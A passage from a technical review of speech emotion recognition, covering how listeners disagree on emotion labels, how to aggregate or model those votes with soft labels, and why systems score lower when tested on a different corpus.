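Agreement is far higher on the balanced set, although the questionnaire was the same throughout. Busso and colleagues attribute the low figures for the unselected set, where about 46% of turns are neutral, to neutral speech being harder to judge. The mix of emotions also affects the coefficients arithmetically, as in the example of the two telephone lines. The balanced set also leaves out the turns on which no emotion won the vote, which make up 19% of the unselected set and 18% of the whole corpus. Dropping clips that listeners disagree about will raise almost any coefficient. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) recommends discarding clips with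 an agreement score below 0.71, which raises alpha for the rest to 0.667. For everyday podcast speech, the kappa of 0.294 is probably the best guide to agreement.

*Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of only 0.174 for emotion categories in an earlier release. The students' work may account for much of the rise to 0.411, but the two teams may also have calculated kappa differently.

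Acted speech can produce much higher agreement. In *EmoTale* (2025), an acted Danish corpus, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. But acting doesn't guarantee high agreement. *Style Amnesia* (2025) cites an alpha of 0.42 for CREMA-D, where people also spoke fixed sentences on instruction.

### The same podcasts, rated with a joystick

A companion corpus, *MSP-Conversation* (Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the rating method changes the result. It contains 310 conversations from the same podcasts, totalling 77 hours. Raters listened to stretches of three to seven minutes and moved a joystick as their impression changed, rating one scale at a time from −100 to 100. At least six people rated each stretch on each scale. The researchers shifted the ratings three seconds earlier to allow for reaction time.

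They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.849 for valence, 0.758 for arousal and 0.745 for dominance. These figures are much higher than the Krippendorff's alpha values for MSP-Podcast, but the two statistics are not directly comparable. Krippendorff's alpha reflects how closely individual ratings match. Cronbach's alpha, in its usual form, estimates how reliable the panel's average rating is. It ignores constant differences between raters, so a rater who always scores 20 points above the others does not lower it.

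Martinez-Lucas, Lin and Busso (2022) had already made a fairer comparison, using earlier versions of both corpora, in *Analyzing Continuous-Time and Sentence-Level Annotations for Speech Emotion Recognition*. They took the 2,884 clips found in both, reduced each joystick trace to one number per clip, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha for both kinds of rating. They tried several ways of reducing the traces, and the table gives the best result for each scale.

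| | Single clips | Joystick |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.353 | 0.410 |
| Arousal | 0.308 | 0.129 |
| Dominance | 0.228 | 0.086 |

With the joystick, raters agreed somewhat more about valence and much less about arousal and dominance. They had heard the conversation up to that point, which probably helped them judge whether a remark was friendly. But they had to react at once and choose from about 200 positions instead of seven, which leaves more room for small differences.

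The two methods also produce different ratings for the same speech. On the 12,555 clips that the final versions share, the two panels' average ratings correlate at 0.46 for valence, 0.53 for arousal and 0.44 for dominance.

### What the listener heard just before

An agreement coefficient measures how much people disagree, but not why. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026), a study of written text, points out that two people may choose different labels because a passage carries both emotions, because they draw the line between two categories differently, or because one of them left the field blank. Listeners also disagree with their own earlier answers. *Style Amnesia* cites a finding that listeners who judged the same clip at two different times gave the same answer about 70% of the time.

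One reason for such wavering may be affective priming, the influence of one emotional impression on the next. MSP-Podcast's raters heard clips in random order, so the same clip might follow three cheerful ones for one rater and three gloomy ones for another. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues compared each rating with the average that other people gave the same clip, and grouped the ratings by the scores the rater had given in the preceding two minutes. Raters scored a clip higher than other people did after a run of high scores and lower after a run of low ones, with hardly any difference after middling scores. A rater whose last three valence scores were 1, 1 and 2 scored the next clip about 0.69 points below other people, on average. The same tendency appeared in the category labels and in a podcast corpus in Taiwanese Mandarin.

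Raters' habits could produce much of this pattern. A person who gives 6 or 7 to nearly everything will have high scores in the preceding two minutes and a high score now, even if the earlier clips had no influence. A bot that always answers "happy" would look like an extreme case of priming. Grouping the ratings by how other people rated the preceding clips would be a cleaner test. Only about 4,100 of the 890,851 ratings in that release followed a run of very low or very high valence scores.

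Martinez-Lucas and colleagues also estimated how much priming had shifted each clip's average rating. Alpha for valence was about 0.6 among the clips with the smallest shifts, 0.33 among the fifth of clips shifted furthest down, and 0.26 among the fifth shifted furthest up. But many clips in those last two groups had an estimated shift of only about a tenth of a point, which seems too little to halve alpha. The groups probably differ in other ways, such as who rated the clips and when.

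Listeners who hear utterances in random order also miss what the speaker said earlier. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of order in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*. They recorded 28 people answering personal questions, such as what had embarrassed them, once during their university's exam period and once after it. They cut the answers into 2,574 utterances. Online workers rated these for valence and activation (another word for arousal), either shuffled across all speakers or in the order they were spoken. Eight workers rated each utterance in each condition.

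Workers who heard the utterances in shuffled order agreed with each other more closely than those who heard them in the original order. Their ratings differed by 1.07 for valence and 1.55 for activation, compared with 1.14 and 1.62 in the original order. But the original-order ratings were closer to the speakers' self-reports, which makes them more valid if the aim is to capture what speakers felt. For valence, their average distance from the self-report was 1.14 in the exam-period recordings and 1.12 in the later ones, compared with 1.20 in both for the shuffled ratings.

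The differences are small, and the design may favour the original order. Speakers rated themselves once, after each answer, so their ratings describe the whole answer. A worker who follows the answer from the start may also be judging its overall mood, which a worker who hears one utterance out of context can't do. However, Martinez-Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richard Cauldwell in which context changed the judgement outright, with the same listeners hearing a sentence as angry in isolation but as neutral within its conversation.

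### Seeing the speaker

Chou, Wu and Lee (2024), in *Stimulus Modality Matters*, measured how much seeing the actor changes emotion labels. They used CREMA-D, which has separate votes on the voice, the face, and both together. They calculated each emotion's share of the votes in each condition and compared the conditions using the concordance correlation coefficient. Agreement with the labels from video with sound was 0.573 for the voice alone and 0.805 for the face alone. So people who can see and hear an actor vote mostly as they would from the face alone.

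To see what this means for audio-only systems, Chou and colleagues trained the same kind of system on each set of CREMA-D labels and tested it against each set, always with sound as the only input. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

| Labels used for training | Tested on voice-only labels | Tested on labels from video with sound |
|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 0.712 | 0.642 |
| Video with sound | 0.649 | 0.708 |

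Chou and colleagues conclude that voice-only labels are better for training, but their results support this only when the test labels also come from voice alone. In both columns, the system did about six points better when its training and test labels came from the same condition. The choice therefore depends on the application. A telephone service, for example, should use voice-only labels because its callers can't see the employee.

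### The list of permitted answers

Some disagreement comes from the choice of labels on the questionnaire. In IEMOCAP, leaving out "frustration" would have hidden many of the splits between that label and anger. If two raters choose anger and one chooses frustration, merging the two categories makes the vote unanimous without changing what anyone heard.

Removing an option can also force people into a wrong answer. MSP-Podcast's raters most often used the "other" field to type "confused", "excited" or "concerned". Without that field, raters who hear concern might choose sadness, fear or neutral, and they might not all choose the same one. Raters also differ in how they use a long list. Öhman and colleagues found two such differences in a large collection of text labels covering 27 emotions plus neutral. Some raters tick more labels than others for the same item, and raters vary in which neighbouring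 emotions they are willing to tick together.

Two raters using a scale may disagree about whether an emotion is present, or agree that it is present but disagree about its strength. Öhman and colleagues could measure these two kinds of disagreement separately in a corpus where people scored every emotion from 0 to 3, which is not possible with a single primary label per clip.

### Culture and carelessness

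Corpus builders often try to prevent cultural disagreement instead of measuring it. Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues chose raters who had lived in the United States for a long time because cultural background affects how people perceive emotion, and Jaiswal and colleagues accepted only native English speakers in the United States. Both decisions make sense for American speech, but the resulting coefficients don't measure how far an American and an Indian listener would agree. Comparing them with results from the Mandarin podcast corpus doesn't isolate the effect of culture either, because both the clips and the raters are different. An experiment on culture needs listeners from several countries to judge the same voices, as Cowen and Keltner's did. Even given their result, listeners could still disagree about individual clips, especially ambiguous ones.

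Careless labelling can look like disagreement. Three people labelled the emotions in Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* for Öhman and colleagues. One named an emotion for only 184 of 1,677 passages, while the other two named one for 1,593 and 1,369. A program that treats every blank as "no emotion" would count most of the first person's blanks as disagreement.

Low agreement is a risky test for carelessness, because it also catches conscientious raters who hear the clips differently from the majority. Other evidence is safer. Jaiswal and colleagues discarded work finished in less time than the recording lasted. A batch of identical answers is also suspicious, and a researcher can play a few clips twice to see whether a rater gives the same answers.

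### What more raters can and cannot fix

Adding raters makes their average steadier, because individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If *r* is the correlation between two single raters, the reliability of the average of *n* raters is

$$R_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

Reliability here means the expected correlation between this average and the average of another panel of the same size, drawn from the same kind of people.

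| Raters per clip | If *r* = 0.3 | If *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The first few raters improve reliability most. The formula also makes the two podcast corpora easier to compare, and most of the large gap between their published figures disappears. Krippendorff's alpha for a scale is roughly comparable to *r*, so MSP-Podcast's 0.508, 0.441 and 0.386 correspond to reliabilities of about 0.84, 0.80 and 0.76 for an average of five raters. MSP-Conversation's values of Cronbach's alpha, for panels of at least six, were 0.85, 0.76 and 0.75.

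Averaging removes only errors that differ from rater to rater. In MSP-Podcast each rater hears the clips in a different random order, so the effects of priming should largely cancel out. But if all the raters watch the actor's face, or all hear the sentence without the surrounding conversation, they share the same influence, and adding raters won't remove it. The same goes for the clear speech that listeners heard as angry. Suppose the speakers' anger is really 1 on a seven-point scale, but listeners' ratings centre on 3, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of five listeners will typically be within about half a point of 3, and the average of 100 within about a tenth of a point, so both will be about two points too high.

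There is a similar limit for felt emotion. If a single listener's ratings correlate at *v* with speakers' own reports, the average of *n* listeners correlates with those reports at

$$v_n = v\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}}$$

With *v* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.5, five listeners reach 0.32 and twenty reach 0.35. A thousand listeners would also reach only 0.35, although their average would be almost perfectly reliable.

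## Should disagreement be removed, averaged or predicted?

Listeners may disagree about a clip however many of them rate it, so researchers have to decide what counts as the correct answer. They can discard the clip, combine the votes into one label, or train a system to predict how the votes divide.

Researchers usually combine ratings on a scale by averaging them, which can produce a rating that nobody gave. If two listeners hear "How lovely to hear from you" as warm and rate its valence 6, and two others hear sarcasm and rate it 2, the average is 4, the rating for a neutral remark. Emotion categories can't be averaged, so researchers use voting rules instead.

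### Three rules for the same votes

The majority rule gives a clip a label only if one emotion has more than half of the votes. The plurality rule only requires one emotion to have more votes than any other. The all-inclusive rule keeps every clip and records each emotion's share of the votes. The table applies each rule to five listeners' votes on three clips.

| Votes | Majority | Plurality | All-inclusive |
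|---|---|---|---|
| 3 anger, 1 neutral, 1 sadness | Anger | Anger | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 2 anger, 1 neutral, 1 sadness, 1 happiness | Discard | Anger | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 2 anger, 2 neutral, 1 sadness | Discard | Discard | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |

Chou, Goncalves and colleagues (2024), in *Minority Views Matter*, proposed the all-inclusive rule and counted how many clips the other two rules discard. They used CREMA-D, IEMOCAP, MSP-Podcast and MSP-Improv, in which 12 actors improvise dialogues. Raters for the last two corpora chose one primary emotion and could also tick several secondary ones, so these corpora each appear twice.

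| Labels | Categories | Majority discards | Plurality discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Improv, primary | 4 | 9.20% | 5.63% |
| CREMA-D, voice only | 6 | 35.80% | 8.55% |
| IEMOCAP | 9 | 31.37% | 25.32% |
| MSP-Podcast, primary | 8 | 47.78% | 18.56% |
| MSP-Improv, secondary | 10 | 54.17% | 12.34% |
| MSP-Podcast, secondary | 16 | 89.17% | 29.08% |

The 89% loss is extreme because raters who may tick several of 16 emotions seldom give any one emotion more than half of the ticks. More typical losses are still large. Most studies of IEMOCAP and CREMA-D use the majority rule, which drops about a third of the clips. Studies of MSP-Podcast normally use the plurality rule, which drops almost a fifth.

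Both rules also discard the minority votes on the clips they keep. Chou (2024), in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, calculated that the plurality rule discards an average of 17% of clips but 49% of votes across the same six sets of labels.

### When the discarded clips return to the test

A call-centre system must also handle callers whose tone annotators would disagree about. To see how much the usual tests overstate a system's performance, Chou and colleagues trained classifiers on clips with a majority label and tested them on wider sets of clips. The figures are macro-F1 scores for primary emotions.

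| Corpus | Clips with a majority | Clips with a plurality | Clips with a plurality but no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Improv | 0.512 | 0.507 | 0.300 |
| CREMA-D | 0.591 | 0.532 | 0.381 |
| IEMOCAP | 0.269 | 0.260 | 0.203 |
| MSP-Podcast | 0.214 | 0.184 | 0.143 |

The overall score falls only slightly where few clips return, but the returning clips themselves are much harder in every corpus.

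Tied clips have no single winner, so Chou and colleagues scored the complete test differently. With *C* categories, they counted an emotion as present if its share of the votes exceeded 1/*C*, and applied the same threshold to the system's output. An emotion therefore needs more than a quarter of the votes when there are four categories, but one vote out of five is enough when there are eight. A clip can have several correct answers under this rule, and scores on the complete test are often higher than on the majority clips. For MSP-Podcast, the score is 0.303 on the complete test and 0.214 on the majority clips. The two scores are not comparable, so the table above provides the clean evidence that ambiguous clips lower performance.

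Chou and colleagues also recommend training on all clips. This gave the best result on the complete test in 14 of 18 experiments, but on majority clips in only 7. MSP-Podcast's primary emotions were an exception. With hard labels, training on plurality clips scored 0.403 on the complete test, while training on all clips scored 0.330. But the full training set reached 0.398 in a separate experiment, so details of the training seem to matter as much as the rule for selecting clips. When Chou and colleagues gave all three rules the same number of training clips, the scores were 0.366 for majority, 0.380 for plurality and 0.387 for all-inclusive. These differences are too small to show which rule is best for podcasts.

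EmoDB, one of the most widely used acted corpora, was published without its ambiguous clips. In 1998, ten actors in Berlin spoke ten everyday sentences as if angry, bored, disgusted, afraid, happy, sad or neutral. Twenty students judged the 817 recordings, and the public version included only those whose emotion at least 80% of the students recognised. More than 3,000 studies have cited it, and recent systems recognise its emotions almost perfectly. In 2025, Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues released the 281 missing recordings in *EmoDB 2.0*. The original selection had kept nearly all the angry clips but removed almost half of the sad ones.

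Burkhardt and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six of the speakers and tested it on the other four. The correct answer was always the emotion the actor had been told to express. The figures are unweighted average recall.

| Training clips | Tested on clear clips | Tested on all clips |
|---|---|---|
| Clear clips only | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| All clips | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Scores fell by five or six points when the ambiguous clips were added to the test. Adding ambiguous clips to the training data raised scores on both tests, although some of that gain may come from having more examples. The classifier trained on the full set identified the intended emotion in 78 of the 101 ambiguous test clips, so the instruction evidently affected the sound even where more than a fifth of the students missed the intended emotion.

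Some of these clips may just be poorly acted. Students' agreement on a clip correlated at 0.82 with how natural they thought the speaker sounded, so the original selection favoured convincing performances as well as clear emotions. The team has lost the individual votes and can report only averages. Those votes could have shown whether the students who missed an emotion all heard the same alternative or several different ones.

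### Soft labels and how to score them

The vote shares under the all-inclusive rule are a soft label. Researchers can build one only from a corpus with published individual votes, which Zhang and colleagues found for five of their 35 corpora.

A classifier's scores for the categories are usually probabilities, so a tester can compare them with the vote shares. Let *p<sub>c</sub>* be the share of listeners who chose category *c*, and *q<sub>c</sub>* the probability the model gives it. Two common measures are the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the Brier score:

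$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c},\qquad \text{Brier}(p,q)=\sum_c (q_c-p_c)^2$$

Both are zero when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares, and they grow as the probabilities move away from those shares. Suppose three listeners choose joy and two choose surprise, so the soft label is 0.6 joy and 0.4 surprise. The table shows the scores for four possible answers.

| Probability of joy, surprise | Against the hard label "joy" | Brier score | KL divergence |
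|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | Correct | 0.245 | 0.56 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | Correct | 0.304 | 1.18 |
| 0.40, 0.60 | Wrong | 0.080 | 0.08 |

Accuracy scores the first three answers the same, although the second and third nearly rule out an emotion that two listeners heard. The fourth answer is wrong by the hard label but much closer to the votes than the second or third. The Brier score and KL divergence also differ in how much they penalise overconfidence. Raising the predicted probability from 0.95 to 0.99 barely changes the Brier score but doubles the KL divergence, which becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an emotion that a listener chose.

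Developers can also train on soft labels. In Chou and colleagues' experiments, soft labels with cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, beat hard labels on the complete test in 17 of 18 comparisons. Training directly on KL divergence did worst of all. This is puzzling, because cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus an amount that depends only on the votes, so reducing one reduces the other. The difference probably comes from the software, for example from how it scaled the penalty.

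### Five votes on every clip

*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* gives the fullest comparison of kinds of label. It uses Emozionalmente, an acted Italian corpus of 6,902 clips by 431 speakers, with 986 clips for each of seven emotions. Exactly five people from a pool of 829 listened to each clip.

Removing the votes that listeners had flagged for poor audio raised Krippendorff's alpha only from 0.476 to 0.501. A single listener's vote matched the actor's instruction 66.4% of the time, while the plurality vote of five listeners matched it on 79.1% of clips, because the panel often outvoted one person's mistake. The match was best for neutral clips, at 92%, and worst for fear, at 67%. The most common confusions were between fear and sadness, joy and surprise, and disgust and sadness.

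The closer the vote, the less often the winning category was the intended emotion. Ties went to whichever tied category came first in the study's list.

| Votes for the winner | Clips | Winner matches the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,792 | 100% |
| 4 | 1,909 | 87.0% |
| 3 | 2,070 | 66.3% |
| 2, no tie | 416 | 48.1% |
| Tie | 715 | 60.3% |

The perfect match in the top row is suspicious. On about 250 clips, four of the five listeners agreed on an emotion that the actor had not been asked for, so one would expect all five to have done so on at least a few clips. Perhaps the corpus builders removed the clips where all five did, which would make the actors look easier to understand than they were.

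These counts also limit how well any system could predict one listener's vote. The best possible strategy is to give each clip its most popular answer. That would match every vote on a unanimous clip, four out of five on the next group, and so on:

$$\frac{1{,}792\times1+1{,}909\times0.8+2{,}070\times0.6+1{,}131\times0.4}{6{,}902}\approx0.73$$

This ceiling of about 73% is the author's own calculation, not a result from the study. It is slightly too high because the calculation picks the most popular answer from the same five votes it then tries to match, and a new listener would match that answer less often. The true ceiling can't be much below 66%, since always choosing the emotion the actor was told to portray would match 66.4% of the votes. A system that agreed with individual listeners 70% of the time would therefore have little room to improve. In the same votes, two listeners who heard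 the same clip chose the same emotion only about 55% of the time.

The study compared the actors' instructions, the plurality labels and the soft labels as training material by training only a small classifier on top of each of three speech encoders. No test speakers appeared in the training data. The best classifier for instructions reached a recall of 0.825, and the best for plurality labels reached 0.746. These classifiers were predicting different things, so the gap doesn't mean that listeners' labels make for worse systems. The plurality labels also include ties, where the order of a list determined which answer counted as correct. The classifiers trained on plurality labels were right on 92% of unanimous test clips but only 48% of tied ones.

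Testing every classifier against the same listeners' votes makes the comparison fairer. The next table shows the average result across nine combinations of encoder and classifier for each kind of training label.

| Trained on | Recall, plurality labels | KL divergence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors' instructions | 0.739 | 1.67 | 0.272 |
| Plurality labels | 0.731 | 1.22 | 0.236 |
| Soft labels | 0.736 | 0.51 | 0.162 |

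The choice of training labels hardly affects recall. Even classifiers trained on the actors' instructions predict the emotion with the most votes as well as those trained on plurality labels. But soft labels cut the KL divergence from 1.22 to 0.51, which means that classifiers trained on them give far more realistic probabilities to the other emotions.

Some of that improvement may come from lower confidence in general rather than from predicting which clips listeners disagree on. The study kept the version of each plurality-trained classifier that had the best accuracy on a separate set of clips, and accuracy does not penalise overconfidence. For the soft-label classifiers, it kept the version whose probabilities fitted best.

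Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested label smoothing, which lowers a model's confidence without extra votes. It takes a fixed amount of probability from the winning label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. The test used text, with 100 people judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hard labels gave a KL divergence of 0.226, the best smoothing 0.175 and soft labels 0.136, so smoothing achieved more than half of the gain from soft labels. But it did not help the model distinguish ambiguous items from clear ones. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing, about the same as with hard labels, and rose to 0.64 with soft labels. Speech researchers would need the same comparison to know how much of the Emozionalmente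 result depends on the votes.

### Predicting individual listeners

A soft label records that two of five listeners heard surprise, but not which two. If the same people hear surprise in clip after clip, a system could learn their habits. Such habits seem strong in IEMOCAP. Chou's dissertation, which compares raters on four emotions, reports that 8% of one rater's labels were neutral, compared with 53% of another's. Each rater judged about 6,000 clips, though not exactly the same ones.

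Chou trained a separate network on each of five raters' labels, combined these with two networks trained on everyone's votes, and tested the combined system on majority labels. It reached 61.5% recall, compared with 57.5% for the ordinary hard-label network. Extra training data may also have helped, because individual raters' labels cover clips without a majority, and combining several networks often improves results. A network trained only on the most prolific rater, who had labelled 7,845 clips, reached 59.7%. The result shows that individual votes are useful for training, but it doesn't show how well the system predicts individual raters, because the test used majority labels.

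Tavernor, El-Tawil and Mower Provost (2024), in *The Whole Is Bigger Than the Sum of Its Parts*, gave one network a separate output for each of more than 1,400 raters of MSP-Improv, then combined the predicted ratings into a distribution over a grid of arousal and valence. On podcasts, which the network had not trained on, this came closer to the spread of real ratings than a model that predicted the distribution directly. It still put 51% of the probability in the wrong cells of the grid, compared with 60% for the direct model, and it was worse at predicting the average valence rating.

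A company can't train a new output for every customer, so Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *More Similar than Dissimilar*, matched each new listener to a similar earlier rater. They trained a network with outputs for 1,998 MSP-Podcast raters. For each new listener, they found the output that best predicted the ratings the person had already given to some clips, then used that output for the person's other clips. About 15 to 20 rated clips were usually enough to find a match.

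The table gives the average concordance correlation with individual listeners' ratings. MuSE is the collection of personal answers that Jaiswal and colleagues recorded around an exam period. The last column shows the result of predicting each person's rating from the average of the human ratings for the clip, without a model.

| Ratings to predict | Model of the average rater | Matched rater | Average of human ratings |
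|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Improv, arousal | 0.320 | 0.415 | 0.517 |
| MSP-Improv, valence | 0.290 | 0.329 | 0.754 |
| MuSE, arousal | 0.258 | 0.367 | 0.352 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.391 | 0.458 | 0.602 |

Matching helps on every row, but the human average still predicts an individual's ratings better on three of the four. That comparison is unfair, because the average includes the rating it is supposed to predict. Still, people seem to agree on most of what they hear in valence and to differ more about arousal. Some of the differences may only be in how people use the scale. If the new listener and the matched rater both avoid extreme scores, matching would raise the concordance correlation even if they hear the speech differently. A simple check would be to shift and stretch the average model's predictions to fit each person.

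Disagreement can also start in the clip itself, when the words suggest one emotion and the voice another. *AmbER²* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such conflicts. One part predicts the listeners' votes from the voice, another from the transcript, and a third from both. During training, the combined part learns from the actual vote shares and from the other two parts, giving more weight to whichever came closer to the votes on that clip. If a caller says something polite in an angry voice and most listeners hear anger, the combined part learns more from the voice part than from the transcript part.

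Wu and colleagues compared this with a similar system trained by a more conventional method. They measured the distance from the votes with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a variant of KL divergence that cannot exceed 1. The distance fell from 0.216 with the conventional system to 0.193 on IEMOCAP, and from 0.368 to 0.328 on MSP-Podcast. Accuracy rose on both corpora, to 68% and 52%. But on MSP-Podcast, an F1 score that weights each emotion by how common it is fell from 0.552 to 0.445. This loss is more likely to lie in the common emotions than in ambiguous clips of the rarer ones, which Wu and colleagues blame, because macro-F1, which gives rare emotions more weight, rose from 0.276 to 0.369. A developer whose callers mostly sound neutral might therefore prefer the conventional system.

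### Small panels, mistakes and single answers

Predicting disagreement assumes that the votes measure it well, but five votes are a small sample. Suppose 60% of all Italian listeners would hear joy in a clip and 40% surprise. Only 35% of five-person panels would split three to two for joy, matching the true proportions, and surprise would win in 32%. This sampling error affects the hard label even more than the soft one, because the hard label records a chance majority as a definite answer.

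Small panels also mean that even a perfect model would not score zero. If two random listeners disagree about a clip with probability *d*, a model that predicted the true shares exactly would still have an average Brier score of *d*/5 against five votes. In Emozionalmente, *d* is about 0.45, which gives 0.09 (again the author's own calculation), so more than half of the soft-label classifiers' 0.162 is probably noise in the votes. The part above 0.09 fell from about 0.15 with plurality labels to 0.07 with soft labels, a proportionally larger improvement than in the raw scores.

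The number of votes needed depends on their purpose. When Kohli trained models on smaller samples of each item's 100 judgements, about ten per item gave most of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but the models needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree about. That task had three categories, and emotion corpora with seven or eight may well need more votes. With the five votes per clip usual in MSP-Podcast, soft labels can improve training on average, but a single clip's soft label is weak evidence that the clip is ambiguous.

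Some disagreement is error. The bots that labelled whole batches of podcast clips "happy" would have raised the proportion of "happy" in every soft label they contributed to, while a majority vote would have removed most of their effect. Soft labels therefore need more accurate votes than hard labels do. For written text, *VariErr NLI* (2024) separates mistakes from reasonable differences by asking annotators to explain their labels and later judge whether their own explanations are valid. Listeners may find it harder to explain why a voice sounded angry, so for speech, replaying clips to see whether raters repeat their answers is probably more practical.

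The answer list can also hide disagreement. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) warns that dropping free-text answers and rescaling the rest can overstate agreement. If two listeners choose joy, one chooses surprise and two type "confused", deleting the typed answers raises joy's share from 40% to 67%. Even under the all-inclusive rule, Chou and colleagues removed "other" answers that did not correspond to a listed emotion from their experiments.

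The most practical objection is that many applications need one answer, because a company's telephone system must either transfer a caller or not. A model trained on soft labels can still give its most probable category, and in Emozionalmente this did not reduce recall. The company can also use the model's probabilities to weigh the consequences of each mistake. Suppose that ignoring a caller who sounds angry is four times as bad as transferring a calm one needlessly. The company should then transfer anyone whose probability of sounding angry exceeds 0.2, even when "neutral" is the most probable label. An overconfident model would give many of these callers a probability near zero, so the company would not transfer them.

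## Why do scores fall on a different corpus?

The company's telephone system will have to judge callers whose voices are in no corpus. The closest approximation is a cross-corpus test, in which researchers train a system on one collection of recordings and test it on another. Scores usually fall, sometimes by half or more. The system may be unable to recognise emotion in unfamiliar voices, but the fall may also come from differences between the corpora in their sound, their mix of emotions, their list of categories and the meaning of their labels.

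### Sound, mix, list and meaning

Corpora differ in their microphones, rooms, speakers and languages, all of which change the sound. They also differ in noise, which is the easiest difference to study alone because researchers can add it to clips without changing the labels. Mitra, Romana and colleagues (2025) did this in *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*, using systems trained on MSP-Podcast. One system used Whisper, an encoder trained on 680,000 hours of varied web recordings. Its unweighted average recall over six emotions was 0.68 on clean podcast clips and 0.67 when the speech was only about three times as powerful as the noise. But another system used older measurements of pitch and frequency, and its concordance correlation for valence fell by more than half in the same noise, to 0.14.

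The mix of emotions matters because a system learns how common each emotion is. The SpEmoC and MELD corpora use the same seven emotions, but SpEmoC has a balanced mix, while in MELD, which consists of clips from a television series, neutral is by far the most common label. *SpEmoC* (2026) reports testing one multimodal system, which uses more than sound, on both corpora. When trained on MELD, the system reached an F1 of 74 out of 100 for MELD's neutral clips. When trained on SpEmoC, it reached only 26 on them, and no other emotion's score fell by even half as much. The system trained on MELD, which has few examples of fear, almost never recognised fear in SpEmoC.

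If the two corpora use different categories, the tester has to decide what to do with clips whose category has no match. Most researchers use only four of IEMOCAP's emotions: anger, happiness, sadness and neutral. *M4SER* (2025) therefore discards MELD's surprise, fear and disgust clips before moving a system between the two corpora. Other testers keep such clips and count them as errors, which gives the same system a much lower score.

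Two corpora can also use the same word for different things. In CREMA-D, "anger" usually means a director asked for anger, and in MSP-Podcast it means more listeners chose anger than any other emotion. In the Italian corpus Emozionalmente, the listeners' most popular answer matched the instruction on 79% of clips. A system that identified every instruction would therefore drop from 100% to 79% if a tester scored it against the listeners' answers instead.

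### Four acted emotions, eight podcast emotions

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on acted anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech. On new actors, it recognises 80% of each category and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three. The developer then tests it on 3,200 podcast clips, 400 in each of eight categories. Half of the clips express surprise, fear, disgust or contempt, which the classifier has no labels for. Assume that it spreads these clips evenly over its four labels and still recognises 80% of the other half.

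The table also shows what would happen if the podcast clips had the same mix of emotions as the training data for the 2025 Interspeech challenge. In that data, the four missing emotions make up only about 9% of the clips with one of the eight labels.

| Test | Accuracy | Unweighted average recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four acted emotions, equal numbers | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Eight podcast emotions, equal numbers | 40% | 40% | 0.27 |
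| Eight podcast emotions, unequal numbers | 72% | 40% | 0.36 |

The classifier recognises the four emotions equally well in all three rows. Even if it never confused them, it could not exceed 50% recall on the eight podcast emotions, or a macro-F1 of about 0.42 on the balanced test. Discarding the 1,600 clips for which it has no correct label would bring its score back to 80%.

Now suppose that podcast microphones and unfamiliar voices also reduce the model's recognition of the four emotions from 80% to 60%. Its recall on the balanced test falls to 30%. Of the 50 points between 80% and 30%, 40 are lost because the model's list of answers lacks the other emotions, and 10 because of the sound. Somebody who compares only those two scores might blame the sound for the whole loss.

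### An early study of six corpora

Few researchers had trained a system on one emotion corpus and tested it on another before 2010. *Cross-Corpus Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (Schuller, Vlasenko and colleagues, 2015) summarises a 2010 experiment with six well-known corpora in German, Danish and English. EmoDB and a Danish corpus contain acted speech, eNTERFACE contains speech with induced emotions, and SmartKom contains natural speech from people trying out a computer system. The team used the other two corpora, on stress and on interest, only for training. They left out the Aibo corpus because its speakers are all children, which would have added another difference.

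The study used only emotions that the training and test corpora shared, and tried every set of two to six emotions. It also grouped emotions into high and low arousal, and into positive and negative valence. This grouping showed that the same label could mean different things in different corpora. "Neutral" counted as low arousal in the Danish corpus but as high arousal in the corpus on interest, where the alternative was boredom. With 23 pairings of training and test data and four ways of preparing the measurements, the study produced 1,820 results.

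On the three corpora with acted or induced emotion, recall was well above chance on average, but the error fell to about 20% only for some pairs of emotions. On SmartKom, recall was only slightly above chance. That corpus is noisy, and its labellers used more than the audio, so some of the emotions they labelled may not have been audible. The system also relied on hand-designed measurements.

Neural networks still have this problem. The system in *SETEAB* (2026) averaged 37.5% accuracy when its developers trained it on one of four corpora and tested it on another. This was the highest average among the four systems they compared.

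### VoxEmo's results on acted and natural speech

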